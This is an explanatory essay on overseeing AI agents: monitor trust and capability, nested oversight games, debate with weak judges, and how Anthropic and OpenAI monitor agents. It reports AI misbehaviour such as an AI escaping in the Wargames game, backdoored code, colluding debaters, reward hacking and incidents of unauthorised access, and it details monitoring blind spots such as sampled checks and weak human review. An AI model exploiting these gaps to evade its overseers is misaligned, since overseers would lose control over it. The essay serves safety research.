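The relevant p is the probability that the monitor sides with the agent when the agent is misbehaving on purpose. If the monitor and the agent are copies of the same model, anything that went wrong in training affects both. So even if a developer thinks there is only a 1% chance that the model is untrustworthy, p could be close to 100%. A strong monitor that was trained separately, such as one from another developer, would probably have a lower p.

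For honest mistakes, shared blind spots matter rather than p. Hossain and colleagues' figures suggest that a small judge would miss fewer of a frontier judge's errors than another frontier judge would, but would raise far more false alarms. A developer therefore has to decide which kind of failure worries them more before choosing a monitor.

The most capable monitor available may be the agent itself. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation for misuse right after it replies. On Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, with a 1% false alarm rate. It flagged 94% of the high-priority ones. The assessment takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation, and its quality rises with each new model.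 Since June 2026, it has also revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

This is good evidence that capability helps, but in a case where trust matters less, because the wrongdoer is usually the user. Overseeing agents requires catching the model's own misconduct. The model also assesses itself within the original conversation, the setting in which Khullar and colleagues found that models were too lenient about their own actions. The catch rates measure agreement with another classifier, so they leave out any misuse that both the model and the classifier missed.

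### Is monitoring easier than acting?

If monitoring were much easier than acting, a weaker monitor would be good enough and the trade-off would hardly matter. An agent that secretly misbehaves has to complete its task, carry out the extra steps and keep its account consistent, while the monitor only has to notice one thing that doesn't fit.

Monitoring is much easier than doing the task when the monitor can check work against rules or a log, but only slightly easier when it must judge factual claims or catch a strong agent's coherent mistakes.

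How quickly people respond to a monitor's flags also matters. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of an agent's sabotage attempts and its misses are independent. If the agent makes ten attempts and nobody acts on the flags, there is a 65% chance that at least one gets past the monitor. If the developer shuts the agent down at the first flag, sabotage succeeds only if the monitor misses the first attempt, a 10% chance. A moderately good monitor can therefore be very useful, provided that people act on its flags quickly and a single successful act of sabotage isn't catastrophic.

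Greater capability can help both a monitor and the model it monitors. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier work in which larger models were better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticise. Whether monitoring stays easier than acting depends on which skill improves faster.

### Can each generation check the next?

If a trusted model can oversee a slightly stronger one, developers could use that second model to oversee a third, and so on. Researchers call this nested scalable oversight. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often such a chain would succeed.

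They treat oversight as a game between a guard, which acts as the monitor, and an opponent called Houdini, which tries to defeat it. They used 14 models, from Llama 3.2 3B to ChatGPT-4o, and played them against each other in both roles. From the results, they gave each model two Elo ratings for each game, one as guard and one as Houdini. Only the difference between two ratings matters:

chance that the guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

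G is the guard's rating and H is Houdini's. The guard wins half the time if the ratings are equal, 24% of the time if it is 200 points behind, and 9% of the time if it is 400 points behind.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general capability. As a measure of that, they used its rating from public votes on Chatbot Arena. They expected the relationship to have three parts:

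- Below some level of general capability, g₁, a model can't play the game properly, so its rating stays flat at a low level.
- Between g₁ and a higher level, g₂, its rating rises by α points for each extra point of general capability.
- Above g₂, the model has mastered the game, and its rating stays flat at a high level.

Ratings in a simple counting game followed this shape. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total, and the first to reach 21 wins. Models wrote programs to play the game. The weakest models' programs did badly. Ratings then rose with general capability and levelled off once models found the winning strategy.

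The upper flat part is one way a stronger model can fail to be a better monitor. If the current monitor has already mastered a task, a more capable one won't do it better. This may be why GPT-5.4 did little better than GPT-4o-mini in *AutoRAS*.

### Four oversight games

The four main games are closer to real oversight. In Mafia, five villagers, the guards, try to work out through discussion which player is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and the guard judges who wins.

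In Backdoor Code, Houdini hides a flaw in a working program. The program must still pass its normal tests but give a wrong result on an input Houdini chooses. The guard reads the program without its comments and decides whether it contains a backdoor. In Wargames, Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and the guard plays the company's monitor. Another model narrates the events and decides after five rounds whether the AI escaped.

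The table's last column gives the estimated success rate for a chain of guards when the final Houdini is 400 points above the first guard in general capability. It assumes the developer has chosen the best number of steps.

| Game | Guard's rating as general capability rises | Houdini's rating as general capability rises | Chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | rises faster than Houdini's | rises | 13.5% |
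| Debate | rises | almost flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | rises slowly | rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | rises | almost flat | 9.4% |

At this gap, the chain does barely better in Debate than a judge who picks a side at random, who would be right half the time. The Debate result looks much better than the others, but random play almost never wins the other games.

In Wargames, guards improved with general capability and Houdinis hardly did, yet this game had the lowest oversight success rate. This implies that the guards started far behind, so a favourable trend isn't enough. Engels and colleagues recommend designing oversight so that the guard starts with an advantage and also gains more from extra capability.

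Backdoor Code gives some evidence that monitoring is easier than acting. Even the strongest Houdinis did not succeed much more than half the time against the weakest guards. Stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked. Among working backdoors, those written by stronger models were no more likely to get past the guard. But the programs were short, and people often found the backdoors obvious, so these results may not hold for changes spread across a large codebase.

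### Why a longer chain doesn't always help

Adding steps to a chain makes each gap smaller, but the guard has to win at every step, so the chances multiply. In the simplest case, both ratings rise by one point for each point of general capability. The chance that a chain of n steps succeeds is then:

[1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400)]^(−n)

D is the total gap in general capability. A is the guard's advantage, which is how far its rating exceeds that of a Houdini with the same general capability. The table applies the formula to three cases.

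| Steps | Gap of 400, advantage of 400 | Gap of 800, advantage of 400 | Gap of 400, no advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 58% | 25% | 6% |
| 3 | 56% | 32% | 3% |
| 4 | 52% | 33% | 2% |

If the guard has a 400-point advantage, two steps are best for the smaller gap and four for the larger one. If it has no advantage, each extra step makes oversight less likely to succeed, because it adds another game that the guard will probably lose.

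Even the best chains in this table would be far too unreliable for a safety plan. To succeed 99% of the time across a gap of 400 points, the guard would need an advantage of about 1,120 points, enough to beat an equally capable Houdini in 99.8% of games.

Developers would also have to repeat the process as they built new models. Engels and colleagues suggest measuring the cumulative risk as a half-life, the time until the chance of having kept control falls to 50%. If every chain has a 1% chance of failing and one failure is permanent, the half-life is about 69 chains, compared with about one chain at the success rate for Debate.

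### What the games leave out

These percentages are not forecasts. The 14 models span only 274 points on Chatbot Arena, so the 400-point figures extend the fitted lines beyond the whole range tested. The estimates also assume that ratings keep rising without levelling off. The experiments date from early 2025, so all the models are now old.

More fundamentally, the analysis leaves out whether the guards can be trusted. The prompts told every guard to try to win, so no guard ever sided with Houdini. The calculation also assumes that once a guard wins, the next model can serve as a trusted guard. In practice, a developer who catches a model misbehaving still has to fix it, and a model that passes a test may not be safe.

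The games also leave out much of what makes monitoring hard. In real use most runs are harmless, whereas the villagers in Mafia know that one player is guilty. Backdoor Code counts only programs that Houdini has altered, so a guard that called every program suspicious would never lose. A developer could not use such a monitor because it would flag every harmless run too.

Ratings can't represent shared blind spots either. Each model has one rating as a guard, so the formula gives it the same chance of winning against any two Houdinis with equal ratings, even if one is closely related to it. Multiplying the chances across steps assumes that the steps are independent, and Engels and colleagues note that dependence between steps could make errors build up or shrink.

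The study is still useful for comparing plans. It shows that a chain needs guards with a large advantage over equally capable models, and that developers have to measure this advantage separately for each kind of oversight.

### Debate in front of a weak judge

Debate is meant to avoid the trade-off between trust and capability. Strong models, which need not be trusted, point out each other's mistakes to a judge, which can be a person or a weaker, trusted model. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018. In their first experiments, debaters revealed parts of an image to a judge that saw little of it, which helped the judge classify the image.

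Later experiments on debate gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates about long reading passages did not make human judges significantly more accurate. In 2023 and 2024, debate helped human judges and weaker model judges when only the debaters could read the passage. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, the benefit was smaller or disappeared. Elasky and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the early gains came from debaters quoting the passage rather than helping the judge check an argument. Monitors often have the full transcript, so their situation is closer to the one in which judge and debaters have the same information.

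Elasky and colleagues used that setup in their experiments. In the three pairings where debate helped, it lowered the share of wrong answers that judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers they rejected stayed about the same. Monitors need this kind of improvement, which reduces misses without adding false alarms. Debate still requires a capable judge, because the judge has to check the critic's claims.

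People may benefit more from debate than weaker models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. Judges chose between a true and a false statement, read the debate, and chose again. About half of the judges started with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

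| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after hearing one side | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

People improved by a statistically significant amount, but they were still not good judges. The published percentages imply a group of about 92 people, so their 57.6% accuracy has a margin of error of about 10 points and is not clearly better than guessing. On related questions that the debaters had not discussed, people's accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4% after the debates, a change that could easily be due to chance.

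The two models were far more accurate than people, with or without a debate. They already knew most of the answers, which left less room for improvement. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 is not quite statistically significant. The study still shows that a developer can't assume a debate will help a model judge just because it helps people, but for these reasons it doesn't show that people make better judges than weaker models.

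Carro and colleagues also tested groups of judges. A weighted vote among people was right 65.3% of the time after a debate, compared with 45.8% before it. No way of combining model judges significantly improved accuracy. When several copies of the same kind of judge discussed a case, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it. The pattern reversed when the group included different kinds of judges.

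Debate may be more useful for training models than for judging finished work. Kenton and colleagues found that debate slowed reward hacking when a weaker model supplied the reward. When they prompted the model to behave badly, training still made its answers more accurate, and the improvement was larger with debate than without it. A prompt is much easier to overcome than a goal that a model has learned in training, so this result is only modest evidence about a truly untrustworthy model.

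Debate also depends on the two strong models really opposing each other. Engels and colleagues point out that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. If the debaters are copies of one untrustworthy model, this is the same problem as using a copy of the agent to monitor it.

### What developers do now

In practice, developers often choose monitors for their capability. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators separately test a developer's claims about its monitors, including that they cover every internal use of agents, would detect a rogue deployment inside the company, and are trusted.

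According to Anthropic's February 2026 report, Claude Opus 4.5 was supervising employees' use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, including work by the newer Opus 4.6. For more than 90% of employees, Opus 4.5 checked at least 10% of code edits and commands. Each check covered all the earlier actions in the session as well as the latest one.

A supervisor that runs on a random sample of actions is much more likely to read a bad action early in a long session than one at the end. If it runs on 10% of actions, it has an 89% chance of reading a bad action that is followed by 20 more, but only a 10% chance of reading one that ends the session.

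The report also gives the results of an early test of the supervisor.

| Test cases | Number | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle attacks in synthetic sessions | 187 | 91% |
| Simple attacks generated with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37 | 100% |
| Attacks supplied by Apollo Research scholars | 46 | 98% |
| Real sessions that staff had edited to include misconduct | 5 | 100% |

These results are encouraging, but they provide little evidence about the hardest case. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is much weaker than the model the supervisor had to watch, and METR's results suggest that this gap matters a lot. The edited sessions are the most realistic, but there are only five, so the true catch rate could be as low as about 50%. The results also don't include a false alarm rate.

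The supervisor flagged about 10,000 items a week. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then removed common kinds of false alarm and summarised the rest. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week. Anthropic had not tested the filter, so nobody knew how many real problems it removed. The supervisor and employees had found no actions that would contribute significantly to the kinds of sabotage the report considers.

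Human review was not a strong backup. Claude Code usually asks users to approve any command that is not on their allowlist, but Anthropic found this review weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant. This is probably because almost everything users see is harmless, so they stop being careful. Most users also let the agent change code without asking.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes improvements the company has since made to containment and monitoring, following that summer's incidents of unauthorised access. The company attributes the incidents partly to motivated reasoning in its models. Motivated reasoning also misled the small monitor in Howe and Carroll's experiments.

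OpenAI's layered system doesn't depend on a single model's judgement. The company tests it on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has people try to defeat the monitors. Recorded incidents are real, but they include only misbehaviour that someone noticed. Audits of ordinary traffic can find cases that the monitors missed, as long as the auditors don't rely on a model that misses the same cases.
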